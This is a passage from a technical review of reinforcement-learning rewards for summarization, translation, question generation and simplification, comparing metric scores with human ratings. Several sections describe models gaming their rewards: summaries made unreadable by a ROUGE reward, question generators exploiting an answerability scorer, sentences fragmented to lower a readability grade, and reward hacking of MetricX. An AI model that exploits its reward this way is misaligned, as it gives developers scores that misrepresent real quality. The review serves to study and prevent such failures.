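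They picked 100 CNN/Daily Mail test articles at random and recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each rater saw an article, the human summary and the models' summaries side by side, without knowing where each summary came from. The rater scored every summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and for relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article). Five people rated each summary. The table shows their average scores alongside the ROUGE scores on the whole test set.

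| Training | Readability | Relevance | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 6.76 | 7.14 | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 |
| ROUGE-L reward alone | 4.18 | 6.32 | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 |
| Mixed loss | 7.04 | 7.45 | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 |

Training on the reward alone raised ROUGE-1 by 2.86 points and cut readability by 2.58. Relevance fell by only 0.82, so readers could still find much of the content in badly written summaries. Keeping the likelihood loss alongside the reward restored readability, but ROUGE-1 was 1.29 points lower than with the reward alone. ROUGE-L, the metric used in the reward, was 2.18 points lower, a loss of about 60% of the gain from training on the reward alone.

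The other ROUGE scores barely reflected the difference in readability. The two models trained by reinforcement learning differ by only 0.07 points on ROUGE-2, which was not part of the reward, but raters scored them 2.86 points apart on readability.

The size of the gap is good evidence that the likelihood loss prevented the damage. The evidence that the mixed model writes better than the likelihood-trained one is much weaker. The mixed model led by 0.28 on readability and 0.31 on relevance, and Paulus and colleagues report no margins of error. They also give no ratings for the human summaries, which would show how much room for improvement was left.

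The researchers kept each of the three models from repeating a three-word sequence within a summary, because human summaries in these datasets almost never do so. During generation, they gave a probability of zero to any word that would complete a repeat. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how much each kind of training makes a model repeat itself. The fragments in the ROUGE-only summaries appeared despite this rule. The ratings also cover only the ROUGE-L reward, not the ROUGE-2 reward that Paulus and colleagues tried and dropped.

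Neither question was about whether a summary was true. For the article on Jenson Button's missed race, the mixed model produced "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is grammatical but makes no sense.

The paper's abstract is misleading on the main result because it combines findings from two different models. It gives a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 for "our model" and adds that human evaluation shows higher-quality summaries. The score belongs to the ROUGE-only model, which raters found the least readable, and the human result belongs to the mixed model, which scored 39.87.

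On a second dataset, articles and abstracts from the New York Times, the mixed loss nearly matched the reward alone on ROUGE-1, scoring 47.03 against 47.22, and was slightly ahead on ROUGE-2, with 30.72 against 30.51. Likelihood training alone scored 44.26 on ROUGE-1. Perhaps the likelihood loss protected readability there while barely lowering ROUGE-1, or perhaps the reward did little harm to readability on these shorter summaries. Paulus and colleagues collected human ratings only for CNN/Daily Mail, so we cannot tell which.

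### Google's translation system

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes the neural network that Google built to improve on its phrase-based system, which translated sentences a few words at a time. Wu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning as an optional last stage of training.

Their reward was a new score called GLEU, because BLEU was designed for whole collections of text and works poorly on single sentences. GLEU takes all runs of one to four words, computes their precision and recall against the reference translation, and uses the smaller of the two. A model therefore can't raise its score by padding its output, which lowers precision, or by cutting it short, which lowers recall.

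GLEU still measures resemblance to one reference. In the earlier example about the car and the race, the fluent paraphrase scores 0.15, the jumbled sentence 0.32 and the stutter 0.73.

After likelihood training had converged, Wu, Schuster and colleagues maximized the expected GLEU score plus 0.017 times the likelihood objective. They included the likelihood term to stabilize training, not to protect readability. They stopped when BLEU no longer improved on validation data. For English to French, this stage took about three days, after about six days of training for the basic model.

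| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| English–French BLEU, average of eight models | 38.95 | 39.92 |
| English–German BLEU, average of eight models | 24.67 | 24.60 |
| English–French BLEU, eight models combined | 40.35 | 41.16 |
| English–French human score (0 to 6), eight models combined | 4.46 | 4.44 |

The German models had gained about 0.4 BLEU points on the validation data, but the gain did not carry over to the test data.

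Raters fluent in both languages compared four French translations of each of 500 sentences, scoring them from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar). The translations came from the phrase-based system (average score 3.87), the combined neural models before and after reinforcement learning, and human translators (4.82). The scale combines meaning and grammar, so it measures readability less directly than the summary ratings do.

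Wu, Schuster and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the human score did not rise. The sample of 500 sentences was fairly small, the BLEU gain of 0.81 may have been too small for people to notice, and BLEU may not match what people value in a translation.

Their own figures allow a rough check on the first two explanations. The neural system scored 3.35 BLEU points higher than the phrase-based one and 0.59 higher in the human ratings, or about 0.18 per BLEU point. At that rate, the BLEU gain from reinforcement learning should have raised the human score by about 0.14. If the difference between a rater's scores for two translations of a sentence has a standard deviation of about one point, the average difference over 500 sentences has a standard error of about 0.045, so a gain of 0.14 would probably have been detectable. A mismatch between BLEU and quality is therefore the more likely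 explanation, although a rate measured between two kinds of system may not hold for changes within one kind.

A better search procedure could also produce part of the BLEU gain. With plain beam search, reinforcement learning raised BLEU on the English–French validation data from 30.3 to 32.0. Wu, Schuster and colleagues then adjusted the search to correct for length and to penalize translations that skipped part of the source sentence. With these adjustments, the best scores were 31.4 before reinforcement learning and 32.2 after it, about half the earlier gain. They infer that reinforcement learning had already taught the models not to omit or add content.

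The researchers left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data because the ratings cast doubt on whether it improved translation or only BLEU. Without it, the neural system still made about 60% fewer errors than the phrase-based one.

Google's raters saw neither benefit nor harm from training on the metric. The likelihood term may have prevented harm, or a model may be less likely to become incoherent when writing single sentences than whole summaries. Ratings of a model trained on GLEU alone would help to distinguish these explanations, but Wu, Schuster and colleagues did not collect any.

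### A better reward with the same loss

In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019), Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues kept the mixed loss and looked for a better reward. They first used the ratings from Paulus and colleagues to test how well automatic metrics rank summaries as people do. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

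ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.14 with readability and 0.18 with relevance. A score from the language model BERT correlated more strongly with readability (0.21) but less with relevance (0.08). These correlations are weak partly because the rated summaries include those of the ROUGE-only model, which scored well on ROUGE but were hard to read. But developers need the metric to be reliable for models trained on it.

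The best metric in the comparison was based on answering questions:

1. A program takes sentences from the article and hides a name in each one, which turns the sentence into a question.
2. A question-answering model reads the summary, without the article, and tries to supply the missing name.
3. The metric is the average probability that the model gives to the correct answer.

This metric correlated at 0.33 with readability and 0.31 with relevance. It rewards summaries that contain the important facts, but its scores also depend somewhat on good writing, because the question-answering model learned from ordinary prose and has trouble with garbled text.

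Scialom and colleagues then fitted a weighted sum of three metrics to the ratings: ROUGE-L (weight 0.86), the question-answering probability (2.27) and the overlap between the answers and the correct ones (0.64). They trained one summarizer with this sum as the reward, one with the same three metrics weighted equally, and one with ROUGE-L alone. Three English speakers rated the summaries of 50 new articles.

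| Summaries | Readability | Relevance | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 7.27 | 7.40 | – |
| Likelihood training | 7.07 | 5.82 | 37.44 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 2.14 | 5.48 | 41.60 |
| Three metrics, equal weights | 5.94 | 6.34 | 38.33 |
| Three metrics, fitted weights | 6.96 | 6.21 | 37.94 |

The ROUGE-L reward harmed readability even more than in the earlier experiment. Its summaries often started sensibly but became meaningless as they went on, similar to the fragments that Paulus and colleagues saw toward the end of their summaries.

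This result is a problem for the mixed loss, which Scialom and colleagues say they used in all their reinforcement learning runs. They give the weight only for the two combined rewards, but they describe the ROUGE-L run as consistent with Paulus and colleagues, which suggests the same ratio of 624. If so, the same ratio gave a readability of 7.04 in one network and 2.14 in another. A likely reason is that the likelihood loss probably had very little effect in Scialom and colleagues' run. Their mixed loss raised ROUGE-L by 4.16 points, whereas Paulus and colleagues gained 1.41 points from the mixed loss and less than 4.16 from the reward alone.

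Using the fitted formula as the reward raised the relevance of the summaries by 0.39, but their readability was not significantly different from that under likelihood training.

Scialom and colleagues also conclude that a better reward makes the likelihood loss less necessary, but the lower weight $\gamma$ they cite as evidence made that loss much stronger. $\gamma$ multiplies the reinforcement learning (RL) loss, so lowering it from 0.9984 to 0.5 reduced the RL-to-likelihood ratio from 624 to 1. The fitted reward was also larger, averaging about 1.36 against 0.38 for ROUGE-L with each metric on a 0-to-1 scale, but that offset only a small part of the change. Their readable model therefore had both a better reward and a much stronger likelihood loss, and we can't tell from the ratings how much each contributed.

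The comparison between the two combined rewards is cleaner because both runs used a ratio of 1. Giving ROUGE-L a larger share of the reward lowered readability from 6.96 to 5.94, so the reward matters even with a strong anchor. Both models scored 136.4 on the fitted formula (with each metric on a scale of 0 to 100), so even a metric fitted to human ratings did not reflect the one-point difference in readability.

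### Learned metrics and professional raters

Recent translation systems are trained to score well on learned metrics, neural networks that predict how people would rate a translation. The 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT25) provided an unusually broad test of these systems. In August the organizers published an automatic ranking of the competing systems in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025). They cautioned that it might favor systems that use metrics to choose among several candidate translations, and said a human ranking would replace it.

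Tencent's entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, led the automatic ranking. *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2025) describes its training as a supervised start followed by reinforcement learning. The reward combined the learned metric XCOMET, a score from the language model DeepSeek-V3 and a measure of correct terminology. Late in training the outputs became repetitive, so the developers added a penalty for repetition. The automatic ranking also used a version of XCOMET and scores from language models, so Tencent had in effect optimized its system for measures similar to those used in the ranking.

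*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the human ranking. For most languages, annotators marked the errors in each passage, then scored it from 0 to 100. Tencent's system came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people rated, but in the human ranking it finished first or statistically tied for first in three. The table gives five examples. A range of ranks means that the ratings could not separate the system from its neighbors.

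| Language pair | Automatic rank | Human rank | Human score | Best machine's human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 1 | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English–Russian | 1 | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| English–Estonian | 1 | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| English–Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

Kocmi and colleagues observed that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, which probably explains the Arabic result. The mistake is obvious to a human reader, but they noted that metrics without a reference translation would probably miss it, because these metrics usually have no information about which language the user asked for.

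Kocmi and colleagues suggest that training on the metrics may explain the drop between the two rankings. They saw similar drops for other systems, at least some of which used metrics in training or to choose their output. But nobody rated a version of Tencent's system without reinforcement learning, so the competition does not show whether that stage made the translations better or worse. Tencent's system was still the best in ten language pairs among the smaller, openly available models.

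Tencent's translations seem to have stayed natural. One researcher reexamined 40 documents translated from English to Serbian by eight systems and by human translators, and marked passages that were exceptionally natural and idiomatic. These passages made up around 3.5% of the words in Tencent's translations and about 4.2% in the human ones, but 1% or less for most of the other systems. GemTrans, another system trained with reinforcement learning, had the most, at 5.7%, but it also had errors in 9.6% of its words, many of them in grammatical agreement. One annotator's judgment of 40 documents is limited evidence, but it suggests that a model trained with reinforcement learning can write naturally and still make mistakes.

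Google's translation researchers also revisited whether metric gains are real in *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026). They trained models built from Gemma 3, Google's open language model, with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The reward included the learned metric MetricX and a language model that penalized phrases a native speaker would not use, so part of it targeted readability directly.

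The largest model improved on MetricX in all 55 language pairs. Professional translators then marked errors in ten pairs. Compared with Gemma 3 of the same size, the new model had clearly fewer errors in seven pairs, about the same in the two pairs into German, and more from Japanese to English, where it mistranslated names. For English to German, the MetricX penalty fell from 1.63 to 1.19, while the penalty from the translators' ratings went from 2.2 to 2.3.

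The metrics and the human raters disagree more about the smaller 12-billion-parameter model. It beat the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on MetricX and on COMET22, a learned metric that was not in the reward. But the human raters scored it worse than Gemma 3 in seven of the ten pairs, better in two and the same in one. The automatic tests used different texts and covered more languages, which may account for some of this. Still, a metric outside the reward can miss the same problems as one inside it, so checking with a second metric is a weaker safeguard than it seems.

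The translators did not rate a model trained with only the supervised stage, so their scores cannot separate the effects of the two stages. The supervised stage also depended on the metric, because for much of its training data the developers generated 128 translations of each text with another model and kept those that MetricX scored best.

Other developers have responded by changing the reward. *Mending the Holes* (2026) gives examples of translations that MetricX scores wrongly and connects these errors to reward hacking during training. For its next translation model, Tencent replaced the single score with separate ratings for accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural fit (*HY-MT1.5 Technical Report*, 2025). A language model gives all four ratings, so the fluency reward is still an automatic score that training could exploit.

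### The weights that people have rated

The older experiments used different rewards, networks and rating scales, but they can be arranged by the strength of the likelihood loss.

| Experiment | Reward | RL-to-likelihood ratio | Change in human score from likelihood training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scialom and colleagues | Three metrics, fitted weights | 1 | −0.11 (readability, 1 to 10) |
| Wu, Schuster and colleagues | GLEU | 59 | −0.02 (overall quality, 0 to 6) |
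| Paulus and colleagues | ROUGE-L | 624 | +0.28 (readability, 1 to 10) |
| Scialom and colleagues | ROUGE-L | probably 624 | −4.93 (readability, 1 to 10) |
| Paulus and colleagues | ROUGE-L | no likelihood loss | −2.58 (readability, 1 to 10) |

The ratio alone does not determine how readable the text will be. The two rows with a ratio of about 624 differ by more than five points, which is more than the effect of removing the likelihood loss in the experiment by Paulus and colleagues.

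No one appears to have collected human ratings for a single system across a full range of weights. Scialom and colleagues trained their combined rewards at ratios of 1 and 624 but reported only the results for a ratio of 1, which were better. The wider sweeps in translation and summarization relied on BLEU and ROUGE. With 100 articles and five raters, a sweep of six weights would take 3,000 readings of a short summary, which is little work compared with training the six models.

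Such a sweep would show whether readability declines gradually as the likelihood loss gets weaker or holds steady and then collapses. In the three-output example, gibberish appears only after the ratio passes a threshold, and its share then grows quickly. Paulus and colleagues' ratings cover one model at a ratio of 624 and another with no likelihood loss, so they are compatible with either pattern.

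## Experiments with language-model fluency rewards

The likelihood loss pulls a generator toward one human text for each input. A fluency reward instead gives credit to any output to which a language model assigns high probability, including good paraphrases of the human text. It needs no human reference, so developers can use it when they have only the inputs. But the language model only estimates what human writing looks like, and the generator can learn to exploit errors in that estimate.

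### Building the reward

Developers usually build a fluency reward in four steps.

1. They train a language model on the kind of text they want, or borrow an existing one, and freeze it.
2. The generator samples an output, and the language model gives a probability to each word in it.
3. They average over the length of the output.
4. They multiply the result by a weight and add it to the task reward.

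If $\rho$ is the language model and the output $y$ has $T$ words, the average log-probability is

$$\ell(y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\rho(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

and the perplexity of the output is $e^{-\ell(y)}$.

A fluency reward needs to average log-probability over words, because every extra word lowers the total and a reward based on the total would favor very short outputs. But with averaging, padding a text with stock phrases increases the reward. Suppose ten words have an average log-probability of −4, which is a perplexity of 55. Adding five very predictable words, each with a log-probability of −1, lowers the total from −40 to −45 but raises the average to −3, a perplexity of 20.

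Researchers have turned the average into a reward in several ways. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Comprehension by Text-to-Text Neural Question Generation*, used the negative perplexity, $-e^{-\ell(y)}$. Zhang and Lapata (2017), in *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used $e^{\ell(y)}$, the inverse of the perplexity, which always lies between 0 and 1. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *Keep it Simple*, compared the output with the source text $x$ that the generator was rewriting:

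$$F(x,y)=\min\!\Big(1,\ \max\!\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{\ell(x)-\ell(y)}{1.3}\Big)\Big).$$

This clipped score is 1 when the output is at least as probable as the source, and 0 when the output's perplexity is at least about 3.7 times the source's. Laban and colleagues chose the constant 1.3 because it gives simplifications by professional editors an average score of 0.9.

The choice of formula determines which improvements earn the most.

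| Perplexity of the output | Average log-probability | Negative perplexity | Inverse perplexity | Clipped score (source perplexity 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −5.30 | −200 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 100 | −4.61 | −100 | 0.010 | 0.47 |
| 50 | −3.91 | −50 | 0.020 | 1 |
| 25 | −3.22 | −25 | 0.040 | 1 |

Negative perplexity mostly rewards fixing very bad text, whereas inverse perplexity mostly rewards making fluent text even more predictable. Only the clipped score eventually stops rising as perplexity falls.

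A fourth option is to average the probabilities of the words instead of their logarithms. This is much less sensitive to a single bad word. If nine words out of ten have a probability of 0.5 and the tenth has 0.00001, the average probability falls only from 0.50 to 0.45, but the perplexity rises from 2 to about 6.

Masked language models such as BERT provide another kind of score. They learn to predict hidden words from the text on both sides, so one can hide each word in turn and average the log-probabilities the model gives the hidden words. Repeated phrases can inflate this score, because the model can predict a hidden word in one copy from the other copy.

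All these scores penalize rare words, even when the sentence is perfectly grammatical. The syntactic log-odds ratio corrects for this by subtracting the log-probability that each word would have from its overall frequency $u$ alone:

$$\mathrm{SLOR}(y)=\frac{1}{T}\Big(\log\rho(y)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log u(y_t)\Big).$$

Suppose that in a given sentence the language model gives a common name a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a rare name 1 in a million, and that each probability is ten times the name's probability in text generally. Both names then contribute $\log 10\approx2.3$. But the correction could increase the reward for repetition. Because the model has just seen the rare name, it might give a second mention a probability of 0.1, which would contribute $\log 10^6\approx13.8$. SLOR was designed for evaluating sentences, and none of the training experiments below used it as a reward.

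### Fluent questions and answerable questions

Yuan and colleagues trained a network to write questions that fit a given passage and answer. One reward, for fluency, came from a language model trained on more than 80,000 human-written questions. The other, for answerability, measured how well a question-answering program recovered the intended answer. They started from a likelihood-trained model and kept the likelihood loss during reinforcement learning, so every run had safeguards for readability besides the fluency reward.

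| Training | BLEU | Answerability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 65.3 | 175.7 |
| Fluency reward (weight 0.1) | 9.2 | 61.1 | 155.6 |
| Answerability reward (weight 1) | 10.5 | 74.2 | 300.9 |
| Both (weights 0.25 and 0.5) | 9.2 | 70.2 | 183.1 |
| Human questions | – | 70.5 | 87.7 |

Training with the answerability reward alone produced questions that the question-answering program answered better than it answered human questions, which suggests that the generator was exploiting the reward. Many of these questions put the question word at the end, as in "southern california is famous for what?" This made them resemble the sentence in the passage that contained the answer. This word order is rare in human questions, so perplexity rose. Adding the fluency reward removed most of that rise and kept a little over half of the gain in answerability, but perplexity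 was still twice that of human questions.

The fluency reward also caused failures. With that reward alone, the model generated the question "what is an example of a theory that can be solved in theory?" Its perplexity is 38, less than half the human average, but the program could not recover the intended answer from it. Yuan and colleagues saw a similar effect without any reward. A simpler likelihood-trained network generated vaguer questions and scored only 45.6 on answerability, compared with 65.3 for the better network, yet its perplexity was lower, at 153.2.

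The weights in the table are hard to interpret from the formula alone. If answerability runs from 0 to 1 and perplexity is in the hundreds, weights of 0.5 on answerability and 0.25 on perplexity would make two points of perplexity count as much as the whole range of answerability. Yuan and colleagues probably standardized each reward before weighting it, since they describe rescaling rewards to a mean of zero and a variance of one. They report no human ratings, so the evidence that the fluency reward made questions read better is lower perplexity, which the model was trained to reduce.

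### Which rewards agree with readers

Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020) collected ratings in *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*. They trained question generators on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts, and used three rewards separately and together. The fluency reward was the negative perplexity under a language model made by fine-tuning BERT. The relevance reward came from a classifier trained to tell human-written questions from corrupted ones, such as questions with a wrong name swapped in. The answerability reward was the confidence of a question-answering model. They kept the likelihood loss in every run.

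Workers rated questions for 200 documents, with three people rating each question. The fluency rating depended on the number of grammatical errors, and unreadable questions received the lowest rating.

| Reward | BLEU-4 | Length relative to human questions | Human fluency rating (1 to 5) | Unreadable | Answerable, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.46 | 1.44 | 3.98 | 11.8% | 67% |
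| Fluency | 15.22 | 1.14 | 4.07 | 10.7% | 61% |
| Relevance | 14.83 | 1.25 | 4.24 | 4.4% | 70% |
| Answerability | 13.95 | 1.17 | 3.82 | 11.0% | 46% |
| All three | 15.41 | 1.13 | 4.10 | 10.0% | 53% |

The fluency reward raised BLEU by 1.76 points but the human fluency rating by only 0.09. Much of the BLEU gain probably came from shorter questions, since the original model's were 44% longer than human-written ones. The relevance reward improved fluency more than the fluency reward did, and cut the share of unreadable questions by more than half.

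Training with the answerability reward made questions less answerable. Xie and colleagues traced this to the question-answering model, which tended to give high confidence to "what year" questions. The share of these questions rose from 11% to 45% after this training.

Xie and colleagues also compared each reward with the human ratings. The relevance reward rose with the ratings, while the fluency reward rose only slightly and the answerability reward hardly distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones. They conclude that developers should check a reward against human judgment before training on it. Three rewards are too few to establish a general rule, but the check takes little effort, and here it would have led developers to the right reward.

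Several examples show why the fluency reward was a poor guide. "Dan Smith was born in what year? Dan Smith" received a high reward, while the same faulty question about the film director Kenji Mizoguchi received a low one. The reward penalized the rare name but not the repetition. A question asking when a music company "was born" also received a high reward.

### Simplifying sentences

Zhang and Lapata trained a network to rewrite sentences in simpler language. Their reward had three parts:

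$$r(y)=1\cdot r_{\text{simplicity}}+0.25\cdot r_{\text{relevance}}+0.5\cdot r_{\text{fluency}}.$$

The simplicity reward was based on SARI, a metric that compares the output with the source and a human simplification to score which words it adds, keeps and deletes. Zhang and Lapata added the fluency term because SARI reflects fluency less well than BLEU. The language model for this term was trained on simple sentences. Training began with a likelihood loss and moved to reinforcement learning a few words at a time, as in MIXER, so the final stage had no likelihood loss.

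They tested the result on Newsela, a collection of news articles that professional editors rewrote for children. People rated 100 sentences on scales from 1 to 5.

| Text | Fluency | Preserves the meaning | Simplicity | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 3.63 | 2.99 | 2.56 | 24.12 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.65 | 2.94 | 3.10 | 27.37 |
| Human simplification | 3.90 | 2.81 | 3.42 | – |

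Reinforcement learning made the sentences clearly simpler without making them less fluent. This is much better than the loss of readability in summaries trained on ROUGE alone, but the fluency term may not be the reason. Zhang and Lapata did not train a model without it, and their outputs averaged only 14 words, which leaves little room for the text to break down gradually.

The fluency term may also have been too small to matter much. Lowering the perplexity from 100 to 50 raises the inverse perplexity by 0.01, or 0.005 after weighting. A half-point rise in the simplicity score, on a scale of 100, adds as much to the reward. The term would have been stronger if the language model predicted simple sentences very well. It did not prevent every error, as one output has "so sicker by the past" where the source had "so burdened by the past".

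### Removing the fluency reward

The clearest test of a fluency reward comes from Laban and colleagues. Their system learns to simplify whole paragraphs of news without human simplifications as examples. It starts from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI pretrained on general text. Reinforcement learning then uses no likelihood loss, so only the reward keeps the text readable.

One text-simplification method multiplies three scores to get its reward, instead of adding them. The scores measure simplicity, fluency and coverage of the source's content, each from 0 to 1. With a sum, a very high simplicity score can make up for broken sentences. With a product, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 give only 0.07, while three scores of 0.6 give 0.22, although both sets have the same average. Two further checks set the whole reward to zero if the output is too short or too long, or if it mentions a name that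 is not in the source.

The fluency part combines the clipped score with a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether a person or the generator wrote a paragraph. Laban and colleagues added the discriminator because a frozen language model has fixed flaws that a generator can learn to exploit, for example by changing capitalization. They retrained it after every 2,000 new examples so it could adapt to new exploits.

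Without the fluency reward, the model broke its text into fragments such as "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone". This happened because the simplicity reward uses the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which adds 0.39 grades for each word in the average sentence. Cutting 20-word sentences into five-word pieces lowers the grade by almost six without changing a word. For an article at grade 11, the reward's target was a drop of only 3.6 grades.

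The automatic scores mostly improved.

| Reward | SARI | BLEU | Paragraphs with a lower Lexile grade | Coverage of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.709 | 0.526 | 72% | 0.636 |
| Without fluency | 0.718 | 0.611 | 95% | 0.901 |

The fragments scored better on SARI, BLEU and Lexile (a commercial measure of reading difficulty), none of which was part of the reward. A developer choosing between the two models by these scores would have picked the one with unreadable output.

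Laban and colleagues then tested the full model on readers, who answered questions about news articles. They finished in 143 seconds with the model's simplifications and 174 seconds with the originals, without needing more attempts. Part of the gain came from the shorter texts. After an adjustment for length, readers were about 6% faster than expected with the model's texts and 15% faster with those of professional editors.

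The study did not include the model without the fluency part, so the evidence that this model was unreadable is limited to the sample output and the researchers' description. The experiment also removed the clipped score and the discriminator together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Fluency did not guarantee accuracy. In one article, 54 of 70 library camps took place "virtually", but in the simplified version they were "held mostly".

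### Adding a preference model

Recent work still has to deal with the weakness that clipping addresses. Xue, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Flow of Spans*, trained a generator that writes in phrases as well as single words. They note that the text a language model finds most probable is often repetitive and generic, so they combined the language model's probability $\rho(y)$ with the score $p_{\text{PM}}(y)$ of a preference model, which had learned to rank human continuations above the generator's own:

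$$R(y)=\rho(y)^{\alpha}\,p_{\text{PM}}(y)^{1-\alpha}.$$

Generative flow network training aims to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward $R$, instead of always producing the best one. The distribution it targets maximizes $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log R]+H(\pi)$, so the method is equivalent to using a fluency reward of weight $\alpha$ plus an entropy bonus. The bonus prevents the collapse to a single output that a fluency reward alone would cause.

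Xue and colleagues removed each part of the reward in turn. They measured the results with MAUVE, which compares the distribution of generated text with that of human text, and with a diversity score that falls when text is repetitive.

| Reward | MAUVE, Wikipedia | Diversity, Wikipedia | MAUVE, legal text | Diversity, legal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 31.65 | 92.48 | 32.17 | 93.00 |
| Language model only | 28.25 | 89.91 | 30.49 | 92.53 |
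| Preference model only | 29.09 | 92.77 | 29.79 | 94.72 |

Both parts helped, and the language model alone gave the least varied text, as expected from the argument about repetition. The differences in diversity are small, however, perhaps because the training method already encourages variety. The comparison did not include human ratings.

The preference model, the discriminator in *Keep it Simple* and Xie and colleagues' relevance classifier all learn from examples of both good and bad text. An ordinary language model is trained only on good text, so it doesn't learn to recognize when an improbable sentence is fine or a probable one is faulty. Learned classifiers are harder to train against, though. Pang and He (2020) point out in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* that generators trained on a discriminator's reward have often done worse than those trained on likelihood.

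### The supervised model as the reward

Pang and He used the supervised model's own probability as the reward, but applied it only to human-written texts. Their method, GOLD, never samples from the generator. It goes through the human texts as likelihood training does, and multiplies the update for each word by two numbers:

- the probability that the generator currently gives to the word;
- a reward based on the probabilities that the frozen supervised model gives to that word and the next few.

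With a constant reward, the first factor would make the method maximize the sum of the word probabilities instead of the sum of their logarithms, since $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$. Raising a word's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 increases the log-likelihood as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8. The second change increases GOLD's objective 40 times as much as the first, so GOLD mainly improves words that the model can already predict and has little effect on unlikely ones.

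| Training | Question generation (BLEU) | Perplexity of human questions | News summaries (ROUGE-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 14.23 | 29.25 | 17.10 |
| GOLD, constant reward | 14.96 | 110.58 | 17.16 |
| GOLD, supervised model's probability | 16.10 | 158.45 | 17.81 |

The reward accounts for most of the gain on both tasks. But it also leads the model to give some human wording very low probability, which is why the perplexity of human questions rises so much. Pang and He argue that this is acceptable when a user needs one good output, but less acceptable for creative writing.

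Workers compared 200 pairs of outputs for each task, with BART as the generator. They preferred GOLD's questions in 38% of pairs and the likelihood-trained model's in 28.5%, with the rest tied. For news summaries the figures were 37.5% and 24.5%, but there the workers chose the summary closer in meaning to the human one, so the result is only weak evidence about readability. In a separate test on 736 questions, the likelihood-trained model's ratings dropped sharply for questions longer than 14 words, while GOLD's stayed about the same at all lengths.

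Pang and He warn against using the same reward on text that the generator samples. The supervised model can judge how typical a human sentence is, but it cannot reliably tell good outputs from bad ones among everything a generator might write. They cite work on translation in which searching for the supervised model's most probable output led to empty translations. GOLD avoids this problem by training only on human-written text, but it loses the chance to discover good outputs that no person wrote.

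### A language model inside the decoder

A language model can also be part of the generator. In *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Paulus and colleagues (2018) wanted summaries that copied less from the article. They split the decoder, the part of the network that writes the summary, into two networks. One finds the relevant content in the article, and the other, a language model pretrained on human summaries, supplies the wording. At each step a learned gate controls how much of the language model's internal state is passed on, and the decoder predicts the next word from the two networks combined.

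The reward does not include the language model's probability, so the generator cannot raise its reward by writing generic text. But the objective does not make the generator follow the language model, and reinforcement learning can change how the network uses that model. Kryściński and colleagues therefore kept the mixed loss, at the same ratio of 624 that Paulus and colleagues had used. Kryściński's group set the reward to 0.9 times ROUGE-L plus 0.1 times a novelty score, which is the share of the summary's three-word sequences that do not appear in the article, adjusted for length.

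The language model has only small effects in the ablations in *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization*. The last column gives the share of four-word sequences that are new.

| Training | Language model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | New four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | No | 39.21 | 36.27 | 33.5% |
| Likelihood | Yes | 39.43 | 36.45 | 33.6% |
| Mixed loss, ROUGE-L | No | 41.02 | 38.13 | 32.5% |
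| Mixed loss, ROUGE-L | Yes | 41.06 | 38.01 | 26.3% |
| Mixed loss, ROUGE-L and novelty | No | 40.61 | 38.06 | 50.6% |
| Mixed loss, ROUGE-L and novelty | Yes | 40.72 | 38.14 | 46.9% |

The novelty reward accounted for most of the reduction in copying. With only the ROUGE-L reward, the model that included a language model copied more than the one without it.

Five people rated 100 summaries from the final system for readability on a scale of 1 to 10. The summaries averaged 6.35 (± 0.19), compared with 6.76 and 6.79 for two earlier systems that copied much more. Copying whole phrases from a professional journalist is an easy way to be readable, so the final system may have scored lower because it copied less. Raters did not see a version without the language model, so these results do not show that the language model protected readability.

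### Rewarding a single language

DeepSeek used a much simpler readability reward for its reasoning model R1. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), defines it as the share of words in the model's reasoning that are in the intended language:

$$r_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}.$$

The developers added this reward to those for correct answers and correct format, and used it in both reinforcement learning stages. It complemented R1's supervised start, which had already taught the model a more readable style. Like the clipped score, the reward has a ceiling, so a model that already writes only in English can't increase it further. It doesn't measure grammar or clarity, and a list of random English words would get the maximum score. It can work because it targets one specific fault and the accuracy reward discourages nonsense.

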